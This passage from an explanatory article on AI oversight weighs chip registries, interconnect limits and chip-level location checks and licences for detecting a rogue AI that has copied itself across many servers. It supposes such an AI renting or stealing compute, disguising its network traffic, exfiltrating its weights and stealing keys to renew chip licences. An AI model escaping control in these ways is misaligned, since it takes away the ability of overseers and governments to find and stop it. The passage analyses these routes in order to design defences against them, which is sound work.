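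The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether governments can keep track of chips. Rahman thinks they should register chips by computing power and memory, inspect suspicious sites and reward whistleblowers. A register is especially useful against spread-out training, which needs more hardware than ordinary training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* argues that export controls would remain useful, although training at many sites is harder to detect and shut down.

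Rahman has little confidence in limits on internet speed, because a secret project could easily buy a faster connection. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that a prototype that limits the links between chips withstood basic attempts to bypass it, including with DiLoCo, but had major drawbacks. Both can be right, because inspectors can limit the links only on machines they know about.

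### Owners, traffic and bills

Neither kind of limit would stop an AI from spreading once someone had trained it. Copying a finished model requires no new training, so it adds nothing to the operations that the European rule counts. The draft treaty's cluster limit wouldn't necessarily help either, because an unregistered site with 16 H100s would have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a full copy of the trillion-weight model, and a thousand such sites could each run one.

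But every site would have an owner, an electricity supply and an internet connection, and any of these could reveal the AI. The 16 chips alone would draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as roughly nine American homes use on average. If the AI rented the servers, someone would have to pay, and a bank or cloud company might ask who the customer was. If it stole the computing power, the owner might notice that the servers were busy or slow. A large company running a million instances in its own data centres would not raise suspicion this way, because its machines are expected to be busy.

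Network traffic is a less dependable clue. Rahman estimates that a site could take part in training with less than 40 megabits a second, well below the average American home's download speed, and could disguise its traffic pattern. Moving a whole model is harder to hide. At 100 megabits a second, sending a terabyte of weights takes about 22 hours, and a company that watches or limits the data leaving its servers has a good chance of stopping the transfer. Such controls are worth having before the first copy leaves, because other copies can spread from it.

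Investigators who notice strange activity may not know what is causing it. In RAND's exercise *Infinite Potential*, participants advised the American president during a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of the main needs was to work out who or what was responsible. Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it announced the July attack, and an AI that was trying to hide might be much harder to identify.

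Governments could make the search easier by building controls into the chips. For example, a trusted server could send a chip a request that only that chip can answer. If the answer came back within 2 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 300 kilometres of the server, because light can make a round trip of only 600 kilometres in that time. Several servers could narrow down its position. If many chips suddenly stopped answering, inspectors would have a reason to investigate.

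Chips could also require a licence that expires unless an authority renews it. The authority could then stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence, even without knowing where the chip was, which would partly restore the single off switch that is lost when an AI spreads over many machines. But the authority would have great power over everyone else's computers, and an AI that stole the authority's keys could renew the licences itself. The system would also take years to become effective, because chips already sold would keep working without a licence.
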